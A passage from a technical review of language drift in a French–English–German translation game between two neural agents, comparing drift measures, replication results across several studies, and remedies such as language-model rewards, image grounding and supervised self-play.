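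In principle, R1 can distinguish a synonym from a change of meaning, which English BLEU can't. The words "kid" and "child" accompany similar photographs, so the ranker should place the two captions close together, while "punk" should pull the message towards pictures of people with coloured hair. R1 should also recognise paraphrases of whole phrases. Lee and colleagues offer "a pair of elephants and a large feline" as a good message for the two elephants and the lion. It shares only "elephants and" with the intended wording, so BLEU would be close to zero, but a competent ranker should find the picture of the animals.

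Whether a wrong word changes the outcome depends on the other 19 pictures, though. If only one of the 20 shows anyone sitting on a rock, "a punk sitting on a rock" will probably still retrieve it. Random distractors tend to be different from the target. Faghri and colleagues show a photograph of a blond girl jumping over a puddle. The closest wrong caption in a random batch of 128 describes a woman sitting on the ground among drawings and shrubbery. A message about that photograph could get the girl's age, her clothes and even the puddle wrong and still retrieve the right picture.

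R1 should also be fairly insensitive to grammar. Articles and verb endings rarely help to identify a photograph, so the ranker probably learns little from them, and "child sit rock" may score about as well as a proper sentence. This is why Lu and colleagues pair R1, their measure of semantic drift, with NLL.

### RealNLL: whether the sender could still write like a person

All the measures of English so far start from a message that the sender has written. RealNLL, from *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, starts from the human translation. The researchers give the fine-tuned sender a French caption *f* and compute how probable it finds the human English caption *e*. Written per token, as for NLL, this is

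RealNLL = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *s*(*e*ₜ | *e*₁ … *e*ₜ₋₁, *f*)

where *s* is the sender's probability. The receiver's reward for German has the same form without the averaging, and so does the loss that the sender minimised when it first learned to translate. Since the French is part of the formula, a sender can't do well on RealNLL with fluent sentences about something else.

In the example of the child on the rock, suppose the pretrained sender gives "child" a probability of 60% after "a". During the game it switches to "punk", and the probability of "child" falls to 1%. The RealNLL of the seven-token caption rises by log(60)/7, or 0.58. The increase would be the same if the sender had switched to "kid" instead, so RealNLL is no better than BLEU at distinguishing synonyms from code words.

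RealNLL distinguishes a sender that has replaced a word from one that has only added an alternative. If the sender now gives "child" and "kid" a probability of 45% each, RealNLL rises by only 0.04. English BLEU would drop for every caption in which the sender wrote "kid", because it depends on the word the sender chose, not on the probabilities of the alternatives.

NLL is high when the sender writes messages that people would be unlikely to write, while RealNLL is high when the sender gives low probability to what people do write. The two can therefore move in opposite directions. If a sender writes "a man is outside ." for every picture of a man, its NLL is low because the message is simple and common. But its RealNLL is high because the human captions mention the red race car and the rock wall, and the sender no longer gives such words much probability.

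Lu and colleagues describe the same two directions when they compare remedies for drift. A penalty on improbable messages works in the direction of NLL, while supervised self-play, in which the sender keeps training on the human translations from pretraining, works in the direction of RealNLL. A sender trained with supervised self-play should therefore have an advantage on RealNLL, although it trains on talks and is tested on captions.

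Finally, RealNLL barely detects the repetition that is common in the game's messages. The sender predicts each token from the correct human words before it, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. If the sender would write "table" five more times instead of stopping, RealNLL reflects this only in the low probability of the end-of-sentence symbol, which occurs once per caption and which the researchers may not count.

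## How far does the English drift when only the German is rewarded?

Three groups have trained both models by rewarding only the German and published English BLEU before and after. In two of the studies, the English score fell by about 15 points, more than half of its starting value. In the third, run by Noukhovitch and colleagues in 2022, it fell by only 2.6 points, and they concluded that earlier work had overstated how severe drift is. A year later, the same team repeated the experiment with larger Transformer models, and the score fell by 6.6 points.

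| Task-only training | English BLEU, before → after | German BLEU, before → after | German BLEU, frozen sender | English points lost per German point gained over the frozen sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2019, length cap | 27.18 → 12.38 | 16.30 → 24.51 | 22.37 | 6.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2020, no cap | 29.39 → 14.5 | 15.68 → 27.11 | 22.02 | 2.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2020, length cap | 29.39 → 23.41 | 15.68 → 26.94 | 22.02 | 1.2 |
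| Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2022 | 32.6 → 30.0 | 18.0 → 30.3 | 25.1 | 0.5 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2023, Transformers | 36.2 → 29.6 | 23.8 → 33.2 | 30.8 | 2.8 |

The scores after training are averages over three runs in the 2019 study and five in the later ones. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows roughly how much the English worsens when the sender is allowed to learn.

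### How much the German gains

German BLEU rises a lot in every row, but most of the rise doesn't require the English to change. In Lee and colleagues' 2019 study, it rose by 8.2 points when both models trained and by 6.1 with the sender frozen, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the receiver getting used to captions. The share is similar for the 2023 Transformers and a little under 60% in the other two studies.

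In the study by Lee's team, drift came with very little benefit to the task. Training the sender as well raised the German score by only 2.1 points and lowered the English score by 14.8. Even the German gain is uncertain, because that score varied between the three runs with a standard deviation of 1.5. The German score also remained 6.2 points below the 30.73 that the team's direct French–German model reached.

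The frozen sender isn't a perfect control. It can't drift, but it also can't learn the right English for captions, so it keeps making the mistakes of a model trained on talks. Some of the improvement in German when the sender is unfrozen therefore probably comes from better English. The Transformers' English also improved before it got worse, so its BLEU score fell from its peak by more than the net drop of 6.6 in the table.

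### The 2020 figures

The text of Lu and colleagues' paper doesn't match its results table. The text gives the fall in English BLEU as 10.2 points, but the scores in the table differ by 14.9. For the runs with a length cap, both give a fall of 6.0. The text also gives the frozen sender's gain in German as 5.3 points, while the table implies 6.3. Lu and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. The table is the better guide because it lists the scores with their standard deviations and the checkpoint they come from.

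The other measures also got much worse. NLL under the language model rose from 2.49 to 5.33, equivalent to going from about 12 equally likely choices per token to about 200. R1 fell from 21.9% to 9.7%, not far above the 5% expected from random guessing.

Lu and colleagues also asked 22 participants to choose the better of two English captions. Participants preferred the pretrained sender's message to the task-only sender's in 75% of cases when they could see the French sentence, and in 84% when they could not. This makes it unlikely that English BLEU fell only because the sender had found other good ways to phrase the captions. But the published samples from the task-only sender often end in rows of full stops, which may have put participants off messages that were otherwise not so bad.

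### What the length cap changes

When Lu's team capped messages at the length of the French source, English BLEU fell to 23.41 instead of 14.5. German BLEU was 0.17 lower than without the cap, which is within the noise.

Padding alone could explain nearly all of that difference. The human English captions average about 13 tokens, according to Lee and colleagues' token counts. Suppose a sender that scores 23.41 with 13-token messages adds seven tokens to each that match nothing in the reference. The number of matching n-grams stays the same but the total grows, so the four precisions fall to 13/20, 12/19, 11/18 and 10/17 of their former values. This multiplies their geometric mean by 0.62, and 0.62 × 23.41 is 14.5, the same as the score without the cap. Many of the published samples do end in about six or seven full stops.

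The exact match is partly luck, because Lu's team trained the capped and uncapped senders separately and the senders' messages may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that the part of the message that describes the picture is less damaged than the uncapped score indicates.

That part was damaged too. With the cap, R1 recovered to 18.9%, but NLL only improved from 5.33 to 5.04, still about twice its starting value. Judged by English BLEU alone, the capped sender would seem to have kept most of its English, but its messages were almost as improbable under the language model as the uncapped ones.

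The cap also matters for comparing the studies. With a cap in both, the falls are 14.8 points in the 2019 study by Lee's team and 6.0 in Lu's 2020 study, which differ by more than a factor of two. Lu's main runs had no cap, so their fall of 14.9 points does not replicate the 2019 result, despite the similar figure. The comparison that Noukhovitch and colleagues published in 2022 doesn't show this disagreement because it includes only the uncapped result from 2020.

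### The claim that drift was overstated

The 2022 paper's six authors included Douwe Kiela, who had co-written the 2019 study, and Florian Strub and Aaron Courville, who had co-written the 2020 one. The team set out to reproduce the earlier results and were surprised to find that models trained only on the task did "not drift much" and still translated well.

As far as they could tell, their code differed from the earlier code in three ways. None of the differences explains the gap very well.

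- **The REINFORCE baseline.** Noukhovitch's team used a running average of past rewards instead of the small prediction network of the 2019 study. A badly trained predictor could add noise and so cause drift. But Lu and colleagues trained their sender with the Gumbel estimator, which has no such baseline, and their English fell just as far.
- **Gradient clipping.** Lu and colleagues capped the size of each gradient at 0.1, a setting they mention only for pretraining. Clipping limits how far one unusual batch can move a model, so it should reduce drift if it has any effect.
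- **The order of preprocessing.** Noukhovitch's team split the captions into tokens and then put them in lower case, and the earlier groups did the reverse. This probably changes how the software splits a few abbreviations. It would be surprising if it cost 12 points of BLEU.

They don't list all the differences. They describe the earlier models as LSTMs, like their own, but both earlier groups used GRUs, a simpler kind of recurrent network. They also don't mention a cap on message length. If they used none, their sender must have learned to end its messages without one, because a row of full stops would have lowered its score. That would make the comparison even more favourable to them, and more puzzling.

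The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another possible explanation. Lee and colleagues began at 0.001 and lowered the rate during training, while Lu and colleagues used a constant 0.00001, a hundred times smaller than Lee's starting value. Large steps along a noisy gradient could move a sender far from English before the average reward has much influence. This would fit Lee and colleagues' report that their messages "quickly" stopped looking like English, and could explain why the capped runs of 2020 drifted less. The learning rate can't easily explain the gap between 2020 and 2022, because Noukhovitch and colleagues later wrote that those runs used the same hyperparameters as Lu's.

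The earlier studies aren't fully independent. Lu's team thanks Lee, Cho and Kiela for sharing their original code, whereas Noukhovitch's team built the game for its 2022 study in fairseq, a public toolkit for translation models. An unnoticed quirk in the original code could therefore have affected both findings of large drift, or something in the new set-up could have suppressed drift. Noukhovitch's team also failed to reproduce the benefits of seeded iterated learning, even after months of working with its inventors, so the two set-ups probably differ in some unidentified way.

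### Stronger pretraining

Noukhovitch's models were better translators than Lee's or Lu's when the game began. On held-out TED talks, Noukhovitch's sender scored 38.5, against 34.1 for Lee's and 32.2 for Lu's, and the receiver scored 23.2, against 22.0 and 20.2. The small-game result of Jacob and colleagues is a reason to expect less drift from a pair that starts out better at translating.

Pretraining may well matter, but it can't be the only cause of the drift. Lu's pair was the weakest on the talks, yet under the same length cap it lost less than half as much English as Lee's. The Transformers of 2023 were the strongest, with a sender at 43.85 and a receiver at 29.4, yet they lost more English than the LSTMs had the year before. Each comparison also changes something else, such as the gradient estimator, the architecture or the length of training.

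The scoring software is unlikely to explain why Lee's English score fell so much more than Noukhovitch's. If the new tool raised every score by a fifth, Lee's fall from 27 to 12 would become a fall from about 33 to 15, still much larger than Noukhovitch's fall from 32.6 to 30.0. The software does matter for comparing levels. Noukhovitch's task-only German score of 30.3 is close to the 30.73 of Lee's direct model, but the two scores come from different tools, so they don't show that the chain translates as well as a direct model.

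### When to stop training

Noukhovitch and colleagues think the most reasonable explanation is training time. They say earlier groups ran every method for the same number of updates and so kept training after the German had stopped improving.

Lee and colleagues stopped each run according to German BLEU, and Lu and colleagues report the scores from the point in training where German BLEU was highest. The published scores therefore don't simply reflect what the models produced after the last update.

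The explanation could still be partly right, because choosing a checkpoint by its German alone can favour a late one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has a German BLEU of 26.9 and an English BLEU of 27 after 20,000 updates, and 27.1 and 14.5 after 80,000. Choosing by German BLEU alone would select the second checkpoint, which is 0.2 points better in German and 12.5 points worse in English. If the German has levelled off completely, the highest score occurs at a random point on the plateau, usually well after it began.

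But a different stopping point can't explain the 2019 result. Lee's team already chose the checkpoint by its German score, but gained only 2.1 points in German over the frozen sender, while Noukhovitch's team gained 5.2. Stopping Lee's runs earlier would have preserved some of the English, but it wouldn't have closed the gap in German. Those runs must have gone worse from the start, or from early on.

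The 2020 result is a better candidate, since Lu's team gained 5.1 points over their frozen sender, almost the same as in 2022. An earlier checkpoint might have had nearly as good German and much better English, although another of Lu's experiments counts against this. The team trained senders with seeded iterated learning for 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, then switched to training on the task alone. Each time, English BLEU began to drop sharply straight after the switch, while the German score was still improving. However, these senders had already practised the game before the switch, so they may behave differently from a newly pretrained sender.

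Longer runs confirm that the amount of drift depends on when it is measured. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, by largely the same group as in 2020, reports runs of 200,000 steps in which English BLEU collapsed again under task-only training. With supervised self-play, the English held up well until about 150,000 steps, then collapsed suddenly and reproducibly. Runs stopped at 100,000 steps would have shown no sign of this collapse. The 2022 runs lasted 40,000 updates, although steps in different studies aren't equivalent because the batches and learning rates can differ.

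The number of updates was fixed at 40,000. Noukhovitch's team writes in the introduction that it did no hyperparameter tuning, but says in the appendix that it chose the learning rates so that the sum of the English and German scores would "peak" at around 40,000 updates for every method. In effect, the team adjusted the training to end before the drift outweighed the improvement in German, using the same validation captions on which it reports results. That is a fair way to find out how well task-only training can do. The earlier groups measured what happens when nobody takes the English into account, so their drift should be larger even if the models behave identically.

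### Adding the two scores

The combined score adds the change in English BLEU to the change in German BLEU. Task-only training scores −6.6 in the 2019 study, −3.5 in the 2020 study without the cap, and +9.7 in the 2022 study. Noukhovitch's team prefers this score to German BLEU alone because it counts "performance gain for drift".

However, nothing about the game supports weighting English and German equally. Someone who wants a good German translation and will never read the English should give the English no weight, while someone who wants people to be able to monitor the messages might refuse to lose five English points to gain one German point. The last column of the table shows how much the weighting matters. With equal weights, task-only training beats a frozen sender only if it loses less than one English point for each German point it gains, which is true only of the 2022 LSTMs. If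 an English point were worth more than two German points, the frozen sender would do better there too.

The team's later results make the 2022 finding look less general. With the same equal weights, the 2023 Transformers score +2.8 with task-only training and +7.1 with a frozen sender. In 2022 the team described its first Transformer runs as similar to the LSTM ones, but in 2023, after 50,000 updates, it wrote that task-only training "drifts significantly". The toolkit and scoring software were the same in both years, but the settings may have changed, so it's hard to know whether the extra 10,000 updates made the difference.

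Stopping on the combined score also requires human English captions for the validation set, and most other tasks where people worry about drift have no such references. Researchers working on those tasks would have to use something like NLL instead, which doesn't check the meaning.

In 2023 Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed replacing single scores with a plot of the whole trade-off, which they call a Pareto frontier graph. The German score goes on the horizontal axis and the English score on the vertical, and each method gets a curve showing the best English it achieved at each level of German. Readers can then see how well each method preserves English at the German score they need, without accepting someone else's weighting of the two. They argue that the usual end-point scores depend on an arbitrary number of epochs, because researchers stop training before the drift becomes catastrophic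 instead of waiting for the models to converge. This argument is stronger than the one they made about the earlier studies, because it applies whichever stopping rule those studies used.

### How to separate the causes

The easiest test requires no new training method. Researchers could take one set of task-only runs, save a checkpoint every thousand updates, and apply each stopping rule (best German, best sum, and a fixed number of updates) to the same checkpoints. Any difference in English BLEU would then be due to the stopping rule alone. If the best-German checkpoint had lost 15 points of English BLEU and an earlier one had lost 3 with nearly the same German, Noukhovitch's explanation would be correct for that set-up. If English was already low wherever the German was good, something else would have to be the cause.

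To test the effect of pretraining, researchers could save the sender and receiver at several stages of learning from the TED talks, including when the sender scores about 32, 34 and 38. Each pair would then play the game with identical code. Only the starting skill would differ, so this would be more informative than comparing a GRU from 2019 with an LSTM from 2022. Better pairs also start with better German, so researchers should compare the English at an equal German gain over the frozen sender, say five points.

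The remaining possible causes are the learning rate, the gradient estimator and the length cap. Trying two values of each with two levels of pretraining gives 16 combinations, or 80 runs with five seeds each. Lu's team needed 17 hours for a task-only run of 200,000 steps, so the full set would take about 1,360 hours on similar hardware, or less than two months on one graphics card. It would also be worth running at least one configuration in both the original code and fairseq from the same pretrained weights, because this is the only direct way to find a quirk that neither group has noticed.

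One script should score all the messages, and people should judge a sample of them. Lu's participants compared messages from a sender that had lost 15 points of English BLEU, but no one has had people judge messages from the 2022 sender that lost 2.6. They might find its English as good as before, or they might find a few words that no longer mean what they should, even though BLEU fell only slightly.

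## Do a language-model reward and image grounding stop the drift?

Lee and colleagues tried to stop the drift by adding two rewards to the sender's training, which had previously rewarded only the German translation. One favours messages to which a language model assigns high probability, and the other favours messages that match the photograph the caption describes. The language-model reward recovered between 9 and 13 of the 14.8 points of English BLEU that task-only training had lost. The image reward added one or two points, about as much as the score varied from one training run to the next.

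### The two added rewards

As before, *g* is the human German caption and *m* is the sender's message. Let *q*(*m*) be the probability that the language model gives to the whole message, and let *i* be the photograph. With both additions, the sender's reward is

*R* = log *p*(*g* | *m*) + β₁ log *q*(*m*) + β₂ log *p*(*i* | *m*)

Setting β₂ to zero removes the grounding reward and keeps the language-model reward, and setting β₁ to zero does the reverse. Neither reward changes how the receiver is trained. Lee and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the best, but they report neither the chosen values nor the score they used to compare candidates.

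The picture term comes from a VSE++-type image ranker, the same kind that Lu's team later used to compute R1. Lee and colleagues write the term as a log probability, but they also say that they put the ranking loss into the reward. The ranker produces similarities, and they don't explain how they convert these to log probabilities. Presumably a message received a higher reward when it was closer to its own photograph than to others.

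The researchers hypothesize that the language model keeps the messages fluent while the ranker keeps them on the right subject. They call the first a syntactic constraint and the second a semantic one. This division is a bit too neat, because a language model trained on captions also learns some semantics, such as that children sit on rocks more often than punks do.

Both terms break the symmetry that lets the agents relabel words without losing reward. If the sender and the receiver swap "man" and "table", the German doesn't change, but "an old table looking at a man" is improbable English and fits a different photograph. If they swap "man" and "woman", the language model's score hardly changes, but a good ranker's score should drop. In principle, then, image grounding can penalize swaps that the language model doesn't.

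The language-model reward also has the side effect of penalizing every extra token, because the log probability of a message is a sum over its tokens and no token can add a positive amount. This discourages padding, but it also discourages rare words, which lower the reward the most and often carry the most information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model gives "black" a probability of 5% after "a". Writing the word then lowers the sender's reward by β₁ × log 20, or about 3β₁. Suppose also that reading "black" raises the receiver's probability for "schwarzen" from 15% to 90%, which adds log 6, or about 1.8, to the sender's reward. If we ignore the effect on the other words, the sender gains by including "black" only when β₁ is below 0.6. A reward for matching the picture increases the gain from naming the colour, so the sender can still benefit from including "black"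 at a larger β₁.

Something like this may have happened in the example of the old man in the black jacket. With only the language-model reward, the sender left out the jacket's colour, writing "a old man in a jacket looking on the table" followed by stray quotation marks. The receiver's German left out the colour too. With the grounding reward added, the sender wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table", and the colour returned in the German. This is one of two examples that Lee and colleagues chose to show, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how common it is.

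They also tried giving the language-model reward word by word instead of once per message, but the results were worse. They suspect that the sender learned mainly from the frequent feedback on its English and too little from the German score, which arrives only at the end.

### The 2019 results

Lee and colleagues tried four language models that differed only in their training text: WikiText-103, MS COCO captions, Flickr30k captions, and all three together. Each score is an average over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

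| Language model in the reward | English BLEU, no grounding | English BLEU, with grounding | German BLEU, no grounding | German BLEU, with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.38 (0.67) | 14.20 (1.58) | 24.51 (1.48) | 26.23 (1.08) |
| WikiText-103 | 21.63 (1.25) | 23.65 (1.91) | 26.88 (0.12) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| MS COCO | 25.05 (1.40) | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.66 (0.34) | 27.86 (0.24) |
| Flickr30k | 24.85 (1.14) | 25.99 (1.62) | 27.60 (0.27) | 27.82 (0.41) |
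| all three | 23.60 (1.05) | 24.75 (0.40) | 27.67 (0.39) | 28.08 (0.73) |

Grounding alone recovers only 1.8 of the 14.8 points lost in English, while even the Wikipedia language model recovers more than 9 without any pictures. This is roughly what one would expect if grammar has little effect on the ranker's scores.

The best combination, MS COCO with grounding, ends with an English score of 26.24, 0.9 points below the pretrained sender's 27.18. Its German score is 5.5 points higher than with a frozen sender. English therefore fell by less than 0.2 points for each point gained in German, compared with 6.9 points under task-only training in the same study.

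However, the sender's English can change even when its English BLEU stays close to the starting value. A sender that practises on captions can get better at them, as the 2023 Transformers did before they drifted. An improvement in caption vocabulary could therefore hide some damage, especially when the language model in the reward was also trained on captions.

Protecting the English also improved the German in these runs. German BLEU rose by two to three points with every language model, and its standard deviation fell from 1.48 to between 0.12 and 0.39. One explanation is that the receiver can already translate from English, so it does better with messages that stay close to English. Another is that the task-only runs were poorly optimised, and any steady pull towards sensible messages would have helped. Lee and colleagues favour something close to the first explanation, arguing that the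 two constraints confine the agents to a smaller and more stable set of possible languages.

Lu and colleagues combined a language-model reward with the Gumbel estimator, and this also improved both scores. They gave the reward a weight of 0.1 and found no better value, but the English still drifted more than under their own method. So the benefit of a language model doesn't depend on REINFORCE, although it only partly prevented the drift in their experiments.

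They did not test a grounding reward and instead copied one of the 2019 results into their table. They chose the row with all three corpora, which has the highest German score but an English score of only 24.75. A reader who knows the 2019 study through that table would think the English score fell by 2.4 points with the combined reward, when it fell by 0.9 in the MS COCO version.

### Is the grounding reward needed?

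Lee and colleagues conclude that the language-model reward "does somewhat mitigate drift, but does not preserve semantic correspondence". "Somewhat" understates the effect, since the reward recovered 63% of the lost English BLEU with the Wikipedia model and 86% with the MS COCO model.

Adding image grounding to the language-model reward raised English BLEU by a further 1.1 to 2.0 points. With three runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 1.9, none of these gains is statistically significant by itself, and neither is the gain from grounding alone. But all five are positive, and they average 1.5 points, with a standard error of about half a point if the runs are independent. Grounding therefore probably helped slightly in this set-up.

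Even that estimate of grounding's benefit may be slightly too high. The grounded version has one more weight to tune, and if the search can set that weight to zero, the grounded version can't do worse on the data used for tuning. Every grounded run also used a ranker trained on the same photographs, so the agreement between the five settings doesn't show that another ranker would help as much.

The choice of text for the language model matters more than image grounding. Moving from Wikipedia to MS COCO captions raised English BLEU by 3.4 points without images, and the MS COCO model alone (25.05) beat the Wikipedia model with grounding (23.65). If there is time for only one improvement, finding better-matched text is a better way to protect the English in this game than training a ranker.

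The language model trained on all three corpora was meant as a control. If pictures help only because the language model is weak, a stronger one should make them redundant. Lee and colleagues describe this model as much stronger and note that grounding still raised the English score with it, from 23.60 to 24.75. But the sender did worse with this model than with either caption model, so it was not stronger for this task. WikiText-103 has about 100 million words, while the Flickr30k captions have about two million. Unless the team balanced the corpora, the combined model learned mostly from Wikipedia. The two caption models are better controls, and grounding added 1.2 and 1.1 points with them.

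The study's significance test doesn't resolve the question either. For each setting, Lee and colleagues took the run with the median German BLEU and compared its English messages, caption by caption, with those of the matching run without grounding. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones outweigh the others. They repeated the test on test sets resampled with replacement and averaged the statistic. At a threshold of 0.02, the difference was significant in every setting.

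The test shows that these two trained models would probably still differ on new captions. It can't show whether the grounding reward caused the difference, because two runs with identical rewards also differ. With a standard deviation of 1.9, two such runs typically differ by about two BLEU points, and on a thousand captions the same test might well find that gap significant too. Comparing two seeds of the same method would have revealed this. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) dealt with the problem in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* by training every system three times and basing their significance tests on all the runs.

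BLEU may understate the benefit of image grounding. The private use of "punk" for "child" appeared under task-only training. Lee and colleagues saw fewer such cases with the language-model reward and none with both rewards. BLEU penalises a code word no more than a harmless synonym, so a reward that removed code words could be worth more than its BLEU gain suggests. However, they report no systematic count, and the absence of observed cases is weak evidence because code words vary from run to run.

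### How far the training data overlap

The ranker and one of the language models were trained on Flickr30k. This could be a problem, because every photograph in Multi30k comes from Flickr30k. Multi30k has about 29,000 captions for training, 1,014 for development and 1,000 for testing (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2023, *Tackling Ambiguity with Images*).

In the worst case, the ranker would have already seen the test photographs with their captions. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they held these out, but they may well have done so by default. Caglayan and colleagues use the 2016 Multi30k test set with what they call the default Flickr30k splits, which suggests that the two datasets have the same thousand test photographs.

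A second kind of overlap would remain even with the test photographs held out. The game withholds the human English caption from both agents, but that caption is one of the five that Flickr30k provides for the photograph. For the training captions, the ranker was probably trained on that exact sentence paired with the picture. When it rewards the sender for a message about the old man, it may be rewarding similarity to a caption it has partly memorized. The withheld English would then reach the sender indirectly, and part of the gain from "grounding" would come from ordinary translation data.

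We can partly check this for the language model, because MS COCO describes a different set of photographs. If remembered captions were a large advantage, the Flickr30k model should have protected the English better than the MS COCO model. It did slightly worse, both with and without grounding. MS COCO is the larger corpus, which could hide a small advantage from remembered captions, but probably not a large one.

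No such comparison exists for the ranker, which Lee and colleagues trained only on Flickr30k. The obvious control is to train a ranker on MS COCO photographs, which would take little compute. A clean split is also practical, since *Lessons learned in multilingual grounded language learning* (Kádár, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) trained similar rankers on Multi30k and tested them on the 1,000 photographs of the 2016 test set.

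### What a photograph can check

Researchers have found that giving pictures directly to a translation model rarely helps when the caption is complete. Caglayan and colleagues trained models to translate Multi30k captions from English into French, with and without the photograph. The text-only model scored 70.6 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. The three models with pictures scored between 70.7 and 70.9, which was not a significant improvement.

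The pictures became useful when the researchers removed words from the English. With the colour words masked, the text-only model chose the right colour 32.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the best models with pictures. For "little girl covering her face with a [masked] towel", the text-only model made the towel white, while the model with the photograph correctly made it blue. Masking the main nouns in the captions had a larger effect, with the pictures raising METEOR scores by up to 4.2 points for French and 2.7 for German. Scores dropped sharply when the models received the wrong photographs.

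*Good for Misconceived Reasons* (2021) also masked words and found that image features helped far more than random noise or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting. So the models were using what the pictures showed when the text was incomplete.

Complete captions seldom leave such gaps. Futeral and colleagues looked up the nouns and verbs of the English test captions in a dictionary of word senses, then checked by hand which captions had a second meaning that only the picture could rule out when translating into French. They found 21 in the 2016 test set of 1,000. A word like "glasses" can cause trouble because French has different words for drinking glasses and spectacles. But an ambiguous word doesn't always make the picture necessary. As Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, "he is holding a bat" needs a picture,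 but "the bank of the river" doesn't. According to *ImgMT* (2026), recent work with large vision-language models suggests the same.

Pictures may still help in the translation game, because they serve a different purpose there. In these experiments the picture supplies information that the text might lack, whereas in the game the French caption already contains the information and the picture is meant to hold English words to their usual meanings. A photograph of a child gives the sender no new information about the scene, but it can still make "punk" a worse choice than "child".

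The results on masked captions are still relevant because a drifting sender deletes and garbles words much as the researchers did on purpose. They suggest that a picture should help most when a message has lost its nouns and colours, and little when a language model and the German reward have preserved those words. The 2019 gains are consistent with this. Grounding added 1.8 points with no language model and 2.0 with the Wikipedia model, but only 1.1 or 1.2 with the two caption models. These differences are too small, given the number of runs, to confirm it.

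A photograph doesn't determine the wording of a message. Kádár and colleagues show a picture that one English speaker described as several Asian people eating around a table. Another caption describes a group of people eating noodles. A German speaker counted three men and two women and mentioned the bowls, the paper cups and a bag. All of these fit the picture, and an ideal ranker would accept any of them. Only the German reward pushes the sender towards the details in the French caption.

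Other parts of meaning can't be seen in a picture. The same photograph fits "a man is climbing a wall" and "a man was climbing a wall", so the ranker can't stop tense from drifting. Negation is worse, because a ranker that has learned to associate the word "hat" with hats may match "a man without a hat" to a picture of a man wearing one. Captions mostly describe what is visible and happening now, so the translation game hardly tests these cases. A grounding reward that worked perfectly here could still let tense, negation, promises and reasons drift in a language that has to express them.

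The grounding reward may also help for reasons unrelated to what is in the picture. The ranker's sentence encoder learned from captions, so it could favour caption-like wording in general, as a second language model would. To test this, one could score every message against an average of all the photographs instead of its own photograph. If English BLEU still rose by a point or two, that gain would have nothing to do with the message's meaning.

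### When a measure becomes part of the reward

Lee and colleagues computed NLL with a language model trained on WikiText-103, the same text used for one of their rewards. A sender trained to produce messages that such a model rates as likely will get a low NLL whether or not the messages are good English, so its low NLL mainly shows that the training worked.

In Lee and colleagues' learning curves, the sender with only the language-model reward reached a slightly lower NLL than the sender with both rewards, but its English BLEU was worse. They read this as fluency gained at the expense of meaning. One would also expect this result if a sender improves less on each extra reward when it is trained on two at once.

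The same applies to R1. A grounded sender should do well on a ranker like the one that trained it, and might do so by exploiting that ranker's mistakes. To check whether its messages still describe the right picture, researchers would need human judges or a different ranker trained on different photographs. The 2019 study reports neither R1 nor human judgements, so its evidence that grounding preserves meaning consists of BLEU scores, word counts and selected examples.

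English BLEU is safer because neither reward uses it directly. But the Flickr30k ranker and the Flickr30k language model were both trained on the collection that contains the reference captions, so English BLEU is not fully independent of the reward in those runs. The row in the table least affected by this overlap is the one with the MS COCO language model and no grounding, where English BLEU reached 25.05 without any pictures or Flickr30k captions.

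## Can a change of training procedure preserve the English without images?

The two rewards that Lee and colleagues added each needed an extra model, a language model for one and an image ranker for the other. Later groups tried to protect the English by changing how the sender is trained. Their main methods use only the human translations already used in pretraining and copies of the sender. Several of these methods kept English BLEU at its starting level with little or no loss in German. One of them, seeded iterated learning (SIL), worked very well for the group that invented it but failed for another.

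Each cell below gives German BLEU, then English BLEU, averaged over five runs. As before, only comparisons within a column are safe.

| Method | Lu and colleagues, 2020 | Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2022–2023, LSTMs | Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2023, Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained pair | 15.7 / 29.4 | 18.0 / 32.6 | 23.8 / 36.2 |
| frozen sender | 22.0 / 29.4 | 25.1 / 32.6 | 30.8 / 36.3 |
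| task-only training | 27.1 / 14.5 | 30.3 / 30.0 | 33.2 / 29.6 |
| language-model reward | – | 30.2 / 31.5 | 33.2 / 30.8 |
| supervised self-play (S2P) | 27.4 / 29.7 | 28.5 / 32.9 | 32.2 / 35.2 |
| seeded iterated learning (SIL) | 28.3 / 29.4 | 24.3 / 27.7 | 28.2 / 27.3 |
| moving-average penalty | – | 29.8 / 32.6 | – |
| Elastic Reset | – | 30.0 / 32.6 | 32.9 / 36.3 |

### Supervised self-play

Supervised self-play continues pretraining during the game, much as the negotiation team of 2017 had done with its human dialogues. In S2P, every training step includes both a batch of captions for the game and a batch of human translations from the TED talks. The sender's total loss is

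*L* = *L*(game) + α *L*(talks)

where *L*(game) is the receiver's error on the human German caption, *L*(talks) is the sender's error on human English translations of French talks, and α is a weight that the researchers choose. The receiver also keeps training on its own English–German talks.

Lu and colleagues tried three weights:

| Weight α | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task-only) | 27.11 | 14.5 |
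| 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 |
| 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 |

S2P's trade-off between the English and German scores, described as inherent, appears only at the higher weights. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 improved the English score by 10.6 points and lowered the German score by 0.08, far less than the variation between runs. Raising it from 1 to 5 improved English by only 1.1 points and lowered German by 2.7. At a weight of 1, S2P did better than task-only training in English and no worse in German.

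Protecting the English lowered German scores more in the later experiments. Compared with task-only training, Noukhovitch and colleagues lost 1.8 German points and gained 2.9 English points with LSTMs, and lost 1.0 and gained 5.6 with Transformers. Their 2022 paper gives the weight as 0.01 in the text and 0.1 in the results table, so it's hard to know whether they were near the best setting.

A short calculation shows what the extra loss can guarantee. Neither part of the total can be negative, so if training brings the total below its starting value, then

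*L*(talks, after) ≤ *L*(talks, before) + *L*(game, before) / α

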